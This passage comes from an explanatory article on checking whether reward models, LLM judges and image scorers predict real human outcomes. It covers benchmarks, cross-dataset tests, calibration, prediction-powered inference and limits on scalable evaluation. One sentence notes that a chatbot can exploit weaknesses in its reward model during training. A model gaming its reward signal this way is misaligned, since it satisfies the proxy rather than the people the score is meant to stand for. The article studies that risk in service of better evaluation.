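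Seven of the 12 metrics use the votes:

- Accuracy is the share of individual votes that the reward model predicts, ignoring ties.
- Three correlations compare the reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots, or its win rates between them, with the human ones.
- Three further metrics check whether the reward model is confident about the right differences between chatbots.

The other five use the correct answers. Two measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and three measure the results when the reward model picks the best of up to 32 answers.

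Frick and colleagues then did a full training run with each of nine reward models. Llama 3.1 8B, a chatbot, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each prompt, the top-scoring answer became the good example and a random one of the others became the bad example. The researchers trained a copy of the chatbot on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely without reinforcement learning. The nine resulting chatbots were on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and, together with three unmodified Llama models, received 12,190 votes.

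Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an online summary of the same work, give each reward model's results on the harder prompts. Five of the nine are enough to see the pattern:

| Reward model | Accuracy on single votes | Rank correlation across 20 chatbots | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
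| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |
| *Original chatbot, no extra training* | – | – | 1178 |

The best reward model raised the chatbot's Arena score by 38 points, which corresponds to beating the original chatbot about 55% of the time. With four of the nine reward models, the score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error, which is about ±10 points for these scores.

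Accuracy on single votes was the best predictor of the final Arena score, while the rank correlations had almost no relationship to it. The Skywork model ranked the 20 chatbots almost perfectly but was barely better than chance on individual votes. This is possible because random errors cancel over the roughly 500 votes per chatbot used for a ranking. They don't cancel in the same way in training, where the chatbot learns from one choice at a time.

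Frick and colleagues suggest that the ranking is the more relevant test for a team that wants to measure versions of its product rather than train them. But ranking 20 very different chatbots correctly is weak evidence that a score can detect small changes to one product.

A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompt predicted the result better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 for accuracy. Frick and colleagues think this is because a chatbot can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the result among these top models. These findings come from only nine reward models, one chatbot and one training method. The headline correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues arrived at it after comparing many combinations of metric and category. The advice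 to look at the worst category is still sensible, since following it takes no extra effort.

In the same results, a crude baseline that judged answers by verbosity matched 59.8% of votes on the hard prompts, a higher share than three of the nine reward models did. On the correctness questions, it picked the right answer over a wrong one only 46% of the time. Teams that report their score's accuracy should also report the accuracy of always choosing the longer output.

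### What a high benchmark score leaves open

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It offers four replies to each of 1,865 prompts, usually one good and three bad, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. One group of prompts has several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these, a reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer well above the wrong ones, with only small differences among the correct answers.

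In the 2025 RewardBench 2 results, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average score, 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. The hardest category was following precise instructions, where no leading model exceeded 66.3%. By March 2026, *IF-RewardBench* described RewardBench 2 as approaching saturation, the point at which top models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them.

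The benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness better for choosing among answers than for training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks, and the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores. They then used 17 reward models to train a chatbot with reinforcement learning. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but all those scoring from about 50% to 68% on the benchmark led to similar quality. Some top scorers hardly helped because they started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 than the chatbot did. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training results, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading it.

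*R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their reasoning, later found similar results. The reward models' accuracy on three benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained chatbots. On one benchmark, all the reward models scored between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range lowers any correlation. But a team choosing among several good reward models faces the same narrow range. On that benchmark, a stricter measure that also considered whether the reasoning was sound had a correlation of 0.95 with chatbot quality.

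Several groups have responded by building specialised benchmarks, and each reports that its own predicts results better than the general ones. IF-RewardBench covers instruction-following, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) covers matching individual users' tastes, though even its best rank correlation with training results was 0.48. For counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) found a correlation of 0.70 for its own benchmark and 0.63 for RewardBench 2, a difference too small to mean much. That study also measured success by similarity to a reference counsellor's wording, which is itself a proxy. In these studies, a benchmark predicts better when its content resembles the task, so a few hundred comparisons from a team's own product are probably more useful than any public ranking.

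One reward model shows how far the two can diverge. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B came sixth in Malik and colleagues' table with 78.4%. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, compared it with the internal reward model of Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, by checking both against human votes on Arena prompts:

| Domain | Arena's internal model | Public Skywork model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
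| Maths | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert questions | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 59.6% |

A model that scores well on RewardBench 2 thus predicted people's votes about code little better than guessing. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reply is right or wrong, while many Arena voters choose between two acceptable replies. Arena's model is four times larger and learned from more than five million human comparisons, presumably many of them from its own site, which gave it an advantage in predicting Arena votes. The tests were also small, and the maths figures rest on 120 pairs, with margins of error of six to eight points. Even so, the gaps for everyday requests and maths are too large for chance to explain.

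Li and colleagues also report calibration errors of only 0.01 to 0.03 for DualEval's predictions of which chatbot's answer will win. They measured these errors against probabilities computed from the reward model's own scores, so the errors don't measure calibration to human votes.

### Scores trained on one dataset and tested on another

Even a careful split leaves a lot unchanged, because the same vendor, instructions and mix of prompts lie behind the training and test sets. A clearer picture comes from training on one public dataset and testing on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, did this with three datasets about helpfulness. Anthropic's contains simple human choices between short replies, HelpSteer3 contains graded human comparisons of much longer ones, and UltraFeedback contains ratings by GPT-4. These are the accuracies of an 8-billion-parameter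 Llama model trained on each dataset's original labels:

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

The HelpSteer3 model scores 18 points lower on Anthropic's data than on its own. About 7 of those points arise because Anthropic's labels are harder to predict, even for a model trained on them. The other 12 or so come from training on the wrong data, since a model trained on Anthropic's data scores 72.6% there and the HelpSteer3 model scores 61.0%. A team should make the same comparison before attributing a good or bad result on new data to the score itself.

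The loss averaged 5.2 points across both model families in the study and three further datasets about harmlessness. The datasets differ in prompts, length, instructions and the source of the judgments, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed to the loss. For example, the preferred replies average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data.

Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a large student model learns from labels produced by a smaller teacher model. Researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 reached 75.7% accuracy on HelpSteer3 but only 54.4% on Anthropic's data, close to chance. Penalising the student for moving too far from its original internal representations raised its accuracy on Anthropic's data to 61.2%. The same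 penalty lowered a Qwen student's accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%, below that of its teacher.

Changing datasets lowered accuracy, and standard weak-to-strong training lowered it by an average of only 1.2 points more. Cleaner labels from the same source would therefore recover little of the lost accuracy. Comparisons from the new source address the larger drop, which came from changing datasets.

### Image scorers trained on different preferences

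The same problem has a longer record in image generation, where three groups built popular scorers from different kinds of human data. ImageReward learned from about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that these annotators scored images for fidelity, harmlessness and how well they matched the prompt. PickScore learned from around 500,000 choices by website visitors who wrote their own prompts. HPSv2, the scorer from *Human Preference Score v2*, learned from 798,000 choices between images made by different generators.

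Which scorer predicts preferences better depends on the test set. On ImageReward's test set, ImageReward predicted 65.1% of preferences correctly and PickScore 62.9%. On HPSv2's test set, PickScore reached 79.8%, a simple predictor of visual appeal 76.8%, and ImageReward 74.0%. HPSv2's test set includes images from many generators, whereas ImageReward's contains only Stable Diffusion images.

A scorer also passes on traits of its training data to the generators it is used to tune. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that many of the website visitors' prompts were sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work, while many of the prompts in HPSv2's dataset had been cleaned up with ChatGPT. A generator tuned with PickScore produced more unsuitable images than one tuned with HPSv2, even for innocent prompts, and its images were also more attractive.

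*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used nine scorers to train two systems that fill in missing parts of pictures. HPSv2 tended to favour bright, detailed, vividly coloured images, and PickScore tended to favour the opposite. PickScore therefore suited the system whose pictures were already vivid, raising GPT-4's rating of them on one benchmark from 79.4 to 82.7, while HPSv2 raised it only to 79.9. For the system with plainer pictures, HPSv2 did slightly better than PickScore (84.7 against 84.2). Averaging each image's rank across all the scorers came second for both systems. Ranks are convenient for combining scorers that use different units. GPT-4's ratings, however, are no substitute for people's.

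Agreement on large differences in quality can hide these quirks. *ImageReward* (2023) describes a test in which people compared each scorer's top-rated image out of 64 with ordinary output from the same generator. People preferred ImageReward's top-rated images 73% of the time, PickScore's 72% and those of the original HPS 67%. All three scorers are useful for weeding out bad images, but these results are little evidence of whether they would agree on two good ones.

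Accuracy drops further on images from new generators. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that PickScore's accuracy fell 14.2 points, from about 80% on HPSv2's test set to 66% on a newer one that draws on a wider range of generators. Raters for the newer set also had more detailed instructions, so the images may not be the only cause. The HPSv3 model, trained on comparisons from the newer collection, reached 76.9% on the newer test set.

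Large general-purpose models now do about as well. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists 74.4% for Gemini 3 Pro on another human-preference benchmark for generated images, and 64.2% for the best open model tested. Without the ceiling for that benchmark, we can't tell how much of Gemini 3 Pro's remaining 26% is error and how much is disagreement between people.

### Who votes on public comparison sites

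Public votes are an appealing second data source because they are cheap and plentiful, but they come from volunteers, and the site decides what those volunteers see.

By January 2024, *Chatbot Arena* (2024) had collected about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, which is too few to estimate how strict or consistent a typical voter is. English accounted for 55% of the votes that Frick and colleagues took from the site, followed by Chinese and Russian with 11% each.

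*3D Arena* (2025) describes a similar site for computer-generated 3D objects, with 123,243 votes from 8,096 users. The paper concludes that no small group of "super voters" dominates, but its figures don't establish this. Only 3.7% of users cast more than 50 votes, but those 300 people could account for anything from an eighth to nearly two thirds of the total. Anyone using such data should count votes per person, and perhaps cap them.

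Chatbot Arena also chooses pairs of models unevenly, deliberately showing more pairs of similar strength because their results are the least certain. A random sample from its log therefore contains many close calls, and the highest accuracy a score can reach on it is probably lower than on comparisons between randomly chosen models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site also showed some companies' models much more often than others' and frequently retired models, and that some companies tested many unreleased variants there. A reward model trained on the log therefore learns from many examples of some companies' house styles and few of others'.

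Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies rising standards on Chatbot Arena, where the public judged many fixed model versions over many months. If voters press the site's "both are bad" button more often for the same two fixed versions on similar questions, their standards have risen. A team that asks only "Which is better?" can't detect a general rise in standards, because voters judge both chatbots more harshly by the same amount.

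### Pooling sources

A team with votes from a vendor, a public site and its own users can fit one score to all of them, provided it lets the sources differ. For comparisons, with A as the output shown first,

P(a person in source s chooses A over B) = sigmoid(aₛ × (r(A) − r(B)) + cₛ)

The score r is the same for all sources. The *scale* aₛ is larger where people choose more consistently, and the *intercept* cₛ accounts for any tendency of people in that source to favour the first output. If two outputs differ by 2 points, careful raters with a scale of 1 choose the better one 88% of the time, while hurried volunteers with a scale of 0.5 do so 73% of the time. Ratings also need their own scale and intercept for each source.

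Lopsided votes in one source can mean either that its raters are consistent or that its pairs are very unequal. *Anchor items*, which people in every source judge, separate the two explanations. If vendor raters prefer A to B by 88% to 12% and volunteers prefer it by 73% to 27%, the log odds are about 2 and 1, so the volunteers' scale is about half the vendor's. Across many anchor pairs, the log odds from the two sources should fall near a straight line, whose slope is the ratio of the scales. Pairs far from the line are worth reading. If vendor raters prefer the short reply and volunteers the long one, no scale or intercept can reconcile them, and pooling would average two different preferences.

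With ten votes per source, the margin of error on a single pair is as much as 30 percentage points either way, so a team needs about a hundred anchor pairs. These should cover the main topics and include both close and one-sided comparisons. If the team repeats some of them every few months with identical outputs, it can detect changes over time.

There is little direct evidence that anchoring works. The closest comes from DualEval, which uses exam questions with known answers as anchors. Li and colleagues gave 18 chatbots these questions and open-ended Arena prompts, then combined each chatbot's exam results and reward-model scores into one ability estimate per domain. In the three domains with exam questions, the rankings produced with Arena's reward model and with the public Skywork reward model correlated at between 0.84 and 0.99. On everyday requests, which had no exam questions, the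 two rankings correlated at only 0.25.

That looks like a strong case for anchors, but both rankings used the same exam results, which would pull them together even if the reward models were useless. Arena's public leaderboards, which rest on human votes, provide a better check:

| Source of the ranking | Coding | Maths | Other expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reward model alone | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
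| Exam questions alone | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Both together | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Adding the public reward model to the exam questions barely changed the correlation with the leaderboard, so the anchors limited the harm from a poor source without making it informative. Arena's own reward model correlated better with the leaderboard alone (0.85 to 0.87) than in combination with exam questions. Anchors that measure a different quality can pull a good source away from the truth, which is a reason to prefer items that people in every source have judged for the same quality.

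Pooling preference datasets often helps. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets, one better for factual accuracy and the other for safety and staying on topic. For every base model they tried, training on both gave a higher average score than training on either alone.

A team can check whether pooling data from several sources helps in a particular case by running a *leave-one-source-out* test, which trains on all the sources but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each source. The lowest accuracy, compared with that source's own ceiling, is a sensible guess at how the score will do on a new source. The team should then add the missing source's training data and test again on the same held-out pairs. A large improvement means the other sources were a poor substitute. If a model trained only on the team's own comparisons beats the pooled model on the team's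 own product, the outside data are doing harm, and the team should give them less weight or drop them.

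## Calibrating the score against a small sample of true outcomes

A score that predicts raters' choices well is still in arbitrary units, so an average of 2.4 for a chatbot's replies is not enough to justify a release. *Calibration* converts the score into the units of the outcome, as the surrogate index does. The team learns the conversion from its outcome sample and can use the same sample to correct any average error in the converted scores.

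### From a score to an expected outcome

The outcome sample should be a random draw from the outputs that the conclusion is about. A team that measures outcomes only for conversations with complaints learns how scores relate to outcomes only for unhappy customers. A team can oversample some kinds of outputs, such as those with very high or low scores, if it records each output's chance of selection and weights the output by one divided by that chance. If the users behind the sample differ from users in general, the team needs similar weights based on users' traits.

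The usual way to learn the conversion is *isotonic regression*, which assumes only that the expected outcome never falls as the score rises. Suppose reviewers grade six replies from 0 to 1 for how fully they solve the customer's problem. In order of preference score, lowest first, the grades are

0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8

Two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both grades in each pair with their average:

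0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.85, 0.85

With more data, it keeps merging neighbours until nothing is out of order. The average grade is 0.55 before and after. A new reply with a score between two of these gets a value in between, and a reply that scores above all six gets 0.85. This flat end is a weakness if a new version's replies score higher than anything in the sample, because good and excellent replies then get the same value. Landesberg and Narayan treat it as a warning sign when more than 5% of scores fall outside the range of the outcome sample.

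With few measured outputs, isotonic regression fits the noise. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) reports simulations in which 95% intervals built on 20 measured outputs contained the true average only 81% to 87% of the time. A straight line is safer for such small samples, and an S-shaped logistic curve suits yes-or-no outcomes. On one set of maths problems, a reward model's scores ranked answers well, with the share of correct answers rising from 8% in the lowest of twelve score bands to 92% in the highest. But taken as probabilities, the raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.47, worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% for every answer. Fitting a logistic curve to 100 marked answers reduced the error to 0.20.

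The curve will be wrong for some outputs if the score favours a trait such as length. To handle this, Landesberg and Narayan first fit a flexible model that predicts the outcome from the score and the reply's length, then rank the replies by that prediction and run isotonic regression on the ranks. In the experiment described below, adding length raised the share of pairs of system versions that they ordered correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%. It also slightly raised the typical error in their estimates of each version's level, from 0.022 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

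A team should use the outcome sample to decide how much to adjust for length, because a blanket penalty can do harm. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a set of machine-written summaries in which length correlated at 0.79 with human quality scores. Removing the effect of length made it harder to find the best summaries. The effect of length also differs between LLM judges. Of the five that *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested, three favored longer answers, a Claude model favored concise ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A team that changes its judge therefore needs to estimate the effect of length again.

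### Adding the mean residual

The team could now average the calibrated predictions and stop, but that average inherits any systematic error in the curve. The correction uses the residuals, which are the measured outcomes minus the predictions:

estimate = mean prediction for all outputs + mean residual for the measured outputs

Suppose the team fitted its curve to version 12 of a support chatbot and wants to know how good version 13 is. The team scores 10,000 of version 13's replies, and the predictions average 0.70. Reviewers grade 200 of these replies, chosen at random, and the grades average 0.05 below the predictions for those same replies. The estimate is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

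If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the predictions one of 0.20, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.30² / 200 + 0.20² / 10,000) = 0.042

so version 13's average is 0.65 ± 0.04. The 200 grades alone would have given a wider interval. If the residuals are unrelated to the predictions, the grades have a standard deviation of √(0.30² + 0.20²) = 0.36, and the margin is 1.96 × 0.36 / √200 = 0.050.

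Machine-learning researchers have called this method *prediction-powered inference* since 2023. It is valid even when the predictions are poor, because the random sample corrects their average error. Van der Laan and van der Laan point out that survey statisticians and medical researchers had used equivalent estimators for decades.

Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 grades. Scoring a million replies instead of 10,000 would narrow the margin only from 0.0418 to 0.0416, while halving it would take about 800 grades. The best split of a budget depends on prices. Minimising the margin for a fixed budget gives

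measured ÷ scored = (residual SD ÷ prediction SD) × √(cost of a score ÷ cost of a measurement)

If a review costs 5,000 times as much as a score, this comes to 1.5 × 0.014, or about 2%, the proportion in the example.

### How much the score adds

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between prediction and outcome. With plenty of scored outputs, a well-calibrated score makes each measured outcome worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) outcomes. In the example, ρ² is 0.20² / (0.20² + 0.30²) = 0.31, so ρ is 0.55 and the 200 grades do the work of about 290. The gain rises slowly at first:

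| Correlation of prediction and outcome | What 200 measured outcomes are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

Halving the margin of error takes a correlation of 0.87.

Real reward models are often near the top of this table when the outcome is a person's vote. Van der Laan and van der Laan used the human votes and reward-model scores from Frick and colleagues' benchmark to estimate each chatbot's win rate from 100 votes. With a linear calibration, the scores reduced the mean squared error by 2.4%, making the estimate as accurate as one from about 102 votes alone. When the outcome was whether an answer was correct, the reduction was 9.8%, equivalent to using 111 labels instead of 100. Disagreement between voters limits any score's correlation with a single vote.

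In the same experiment, using uncalibrated scores in the formula gave a mean squared error about 350 times that of the votes alone. The estimate was still unbiased, but it was noisy because some reward models' scores vary over a range many times wider than 0 to 1, and their residuals vary just as widely. A common safeguard, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. If the predictions are useless, the weight goes to zero and only the measured outcomes count. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that in large samples PPI++ is equivalent to calibrating with a straight line.

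Improving the score raises its correlation with the true outcomes. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) proposes fine-tuning the scoring model on a benchmark's existing human judgments, so that evaluating the next pair of models on that benchmark requires fewer new judgments. A team can do the same with its past outcome samples, provided it keeps the current sample out of training.

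### Error in the curve itself

In the example, the curve came from earlier data. A team without such data has to use the same 200 outputs to fit the curve and to correct it, which makes the residuals misleadingly small. With isotonic regression, their average is always exactly zero. To avoid this, the team can split the 200 outputs into five groups and calculate each group's residuals from a curve fitted to the other four.

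The margin of error also has to account for error in the curve, because another 200 outputs would have produced a different one. Landesberg and Narayan use a bootstrap, in which they resample the prompts with replacement, refit the curve, recalculate the estimate, and repeat this 2,000 times. The spread of the 2,000 estimates includes the error in the curve. Refitting takes very little computation because the reward model doesn't change.

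### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan tested the whole procedure on 4,961 English prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five system versions answered every prompt. The first was Llama 3.3 70B with ordinary instructions. The second used a different random seed, the third used different instructions, and the fourth used a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. They told the fifth to be unhelpful and confusing. A cheap LLM judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every reply.

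The "true outcome" in this experiment was a grade from GPT-5, not from a person, so the results show how well a cheap model's scores predict an expensive model's grades. Both models come from OpenAI, and their grades may share biases that human grades lack. A team calibrating to human experts or to solved problems should therefore expect a weaker correlation and wider intervals. But using GPT-5 to grade every reply let Landesberg and Narayan check each method against a known answer.

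They repeated the analysis with different random samples and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the average GPT-5 grade:

| Method | Intervals containing the true average |
|---|---|
| Raw scores, no calibration | 0% |
| Calibrated, treating the curve as exact | 15–52% |
| Calibrated, allowing for error in the curve | 70–89% |
| Calibrated, with residual correction and bootstrap | 93–99% |

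The raw scores failed because their average was wrong, and a large sample only narrows the interval around that wrong average. These coverage figures leave out the unhelpful version, for which the calibration did not hold.

Calibration improved the estimates of each version's average far more than it improved the rankings. It cut the typical error in a version's average by 72%, from 0.083 to 0.023. Raw scores put 90.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with 94.4% for calibrated scores with length. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful version, which is easy to place last. If both methods always got those four right, accuracy on the other six rose from about 85% to 91%.

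In the most favourable setting, with all the prompts and GPT-5 grades for 5% of one version's replies, the accuracy was 99%. Grading all 25,000 or so replies with GPT-5 would have cost $55. About 250 grades cost $0.55 and the cheap scores cost $3.50, so the total was $4.05, a fourteenth as much. That total excludes the cost of checking whether the curve works for the other four versions. Grading another 200 replies from each with GPT-5 would reduce the saving to about ninefold.

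Landesberg and Narayan also tried reweighting the first version's logged replies to resemble what another version would write, instead of generating new ones. This put only 38% to 47% of pairs in the right order, which is worse than chance. One reason is that the first version rarely wrote the kind of reply that the others often wrote. Generating new replies is cheap, so teams have little reason to reweight old ones.

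### Testing the curve on each new version

Because surrogacy or comparability can fail, a curve fitted to one version may not hold for the next. For their residual test, Landesberg and Narayan recommend measuring 50 to 200 outcomes for each new version. If the mean residual differs significantly from zero, the team should refit the curve with that version's outcomes or avoid claims about the version's level.

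Three of the four new versions in their experiment passed. The unhelpful version failed because its GPT-5 grades averaged 0.31 below the curve's predictions. The cheap judge had scored bad answers too high. A shift that large was easy to detect, since about ten grades would reveal it with a residual standard deviation of 0.30. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, and the results were 0.065 below the predictions. Running the test is especially important when the judge and the chatbot are the same model.

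Smaller shifts are harder to detect. In the support example, the mean residual of −0.05 has a standard error of 0.021, which puts it 2.4 standard errors from zero. The curve therefore fails a test at the usual 5% level, but it would pass at the 1.25% level that Landesberg and Narayan used because they were testing four versions at once. With only 50 grades, the 95% margin on the mean residual would be 0.08, so a pass would be weak evidence when choosing between versions a few points apart. If the team has a random sample of outcomes from the new version, it is better to add the mean residual to the average whether or not the curve passes. The corrected average is then valid for that version even if the curve is not.

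The correction fixes only the average. Suppose 60% of questions concern billing and 40% refunds, and the predictions are 0.04 too low for billing and 0.06 too high for refunds. The mean residual is 0.6 × 0.04 − 0.4 × 0.06 = 0, so the curve passes a check of the mean residual. The team will still overestimate how well it serves customers who want refunds, and if refunds grow to 70% of questions, its overall prediction will be 0.03 too high. A sample of 200 would contain about 80 refund questions, with a margin of ±0.07 on their mean residual, so the team could easily miss the error. Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking residuals in each tenth of the score range. With 20 outcomes in each tenth, the margin is ±0.13, so a team that needs reliable figures for subgroups has to measure many more outcomes in each one.

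Reusing a calibration without any outcomes from the new version can even pick the wrong winner. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that only mark answers right or wrong. A standard correction for these judges, borrowed from medical testing, uses their error rates. If a judge passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and it passed 65% of a model's answers, then the model's true accuracy is

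(0.65 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 70%

The correction's denominator measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and a small denominator magnifies any error. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 5 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a correction that used the same judge error rates for both models estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate (interval 19 to 49). The denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the same error rates couldn't be accurate for both models. Prediction-powered inference, using human-verified labels for each model, correctly ranked Gemma higher but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

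This correction has one advantage over a calibration curve. The curve partly reflects how good the replies in the outcome sample were, so a curve fitted to a weak version tends to underestimate a strong one. When Landesberg and Narayan fitted a curve to comparisons that one side won 30% of the time, then applied it to comparisons that side won 51% of the time, the estimate was 14 points too low. The correction with error rates was off by less than a point on average. However, it discards everything in the score except pass or fail, and its intervals were nine times as wide as the curve's in their main comparison. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds that prediction-powered methods give tighter estimates than this correction, especially when the judge is only slightly more accurate than guessing.

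### The doubling limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on how much any such method can reduce the number of measured outcomes needed. If each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at best double the effective number of measured outcomes, however many answers it marks. They also proved that, for right-or-wrong verdicts, no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

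A high agreement rate is poor evidence that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 accurately. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. In the best case, it flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so ρ² is 0.44 and each measured outcome is worth 1.8 outcomes used without the judge. If it instead flags 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones, ρ² is 0.20 and each outcome is worth 1.25. A judge that passed every answer would also be correct 900 times, but it would add no information.

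The doubling limit matters most for *frontier models*, the most capable new systems, because they may well be better than every available judge. To estimate a success rate of about 90% to within two points, a team needs about 860 verified outcomes without a judge, and still needs at least 430 with a judge no more accurate than the model. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the gain was below a factor of two in nearly all cases, and often well below. The clear exceptions came when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues add that earlier applications of these methods rarely gained more than 50%.

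Skipping the verified outcomes is even worse when evaluating frontier models, which may be more accurate than the judge. For example, if a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, one new model might get all of those right plus another 5%, and a second might get all of those right plus another 10%. Their true accuracies are 85% and 90%, but scoring them against the judge's answers ranks the first model higher, at 95% to 90%, because each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake.

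Landesberg and Narayan's fourteenfold saving is consistent with the theorem. They compared their cost with the cost of grading every reply, which is far more grading than an accurate average requires, and they reused one version's grades for the others. Dorner and colleagues count the verified outcomes needed for an unbiased estimate of one model, without assuming that anything learned from another model applies to it.

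The limit also depends on judging being as hard as answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Checking a program by running it can be much easier than writing it, and a team with plenty of past outcomes may be able to train a specialised judge that spots mistakes better than the model does. The limit applies to human judges too. If hurried crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they mark, their labels are a poor substitute for an expert's.

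### Borrowing a curve from related tasks

A team often wants separate estimates for many topics or customer groups but has only 20 to 40 measured outcomes for each, which is too few to fit a curve for every group. For each group, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, fit the isotonic curve on all the other groups and calculate the mean residual from the group's own outcomes. If the groups differ, the curve predicts badly and the interval widens, but the estimate remains unbiased. The shared calibration that failed in Fiedler's test had no correction from each model's own outcomes.

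The researchers applied the method to 72 tasks about the 2024 US presidential election. Each task asked whether a chatbot changed the substance of its answers when users mentioned a particular race or party. GPT-5 mini estimated how similar two answers were in meaning, and 5,760 people recruited online supplied 14,400 judgments, five for each of 40 pairs of answers per task. Borrowing the curve gave narrower intervals than standard prediction-powered inference. Only some of the answers had human judgments, so the researchers couldn't check how often these intervals contained the true value. In a parallel test that treated GPT-5 mini's ratings as the truth and used the weaker GPT-4o mini as the judge, borrowing the curve gave the smallest errors.

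Borrowing helps only if the relationship between score and outcome is curved. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that a borrowed straight line adds nothing in large samples, because choosing the best weight within each task already rescales the score. They also found that choosing this weight from so few outcomes made the intervals too narrow, and that fixing it at 1 brought coverage closer to the target. For tasks that differ a lot, they suggest blending the borrowed curve with one fitted to the task's own outcomes, which needs more data to work well.

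A support team with 12 topics and 30 graded replies on each could fit the curve for billing to the 330 grades from the other topics, then correct it with the 30 billing grades. If the residuals still had a standard deviation of 0.30, the estimate for billing would have a margin of ±0.11. That is precise enough to spot a topic where the chatbot is failing badly, but not to rank topics that differ by a few points.

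## Using the score to choose between system versions

Using a calibrated score still requires collecting new outcome data for every version. A team that changes its chatbot several times a week can't do that each time, so it wants to know when a higher score is enough to release a change without an A/B test. That depends on whether a change's effect on the score predicts its effect on the outcome, which is the last of the four validity claims described earlier. The team can test this using a log of past changes for which it measured both effects.

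Some companies report encouraging correlations. Meta's figure of 0.95 for heart reactions came from ten versions. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation between simulated tests and live results for support agents at Nubank, a digital bank. The self-service rate there rose by as much as 29 percentage points in live results, and even a crude score should correctly predict the direction of such a large change. Most changes are much smaller, and a team can't use a correlation alone to decide which of those are safe to release untested. Schultzberg works out a rule for making that decision.

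### Noise in the log

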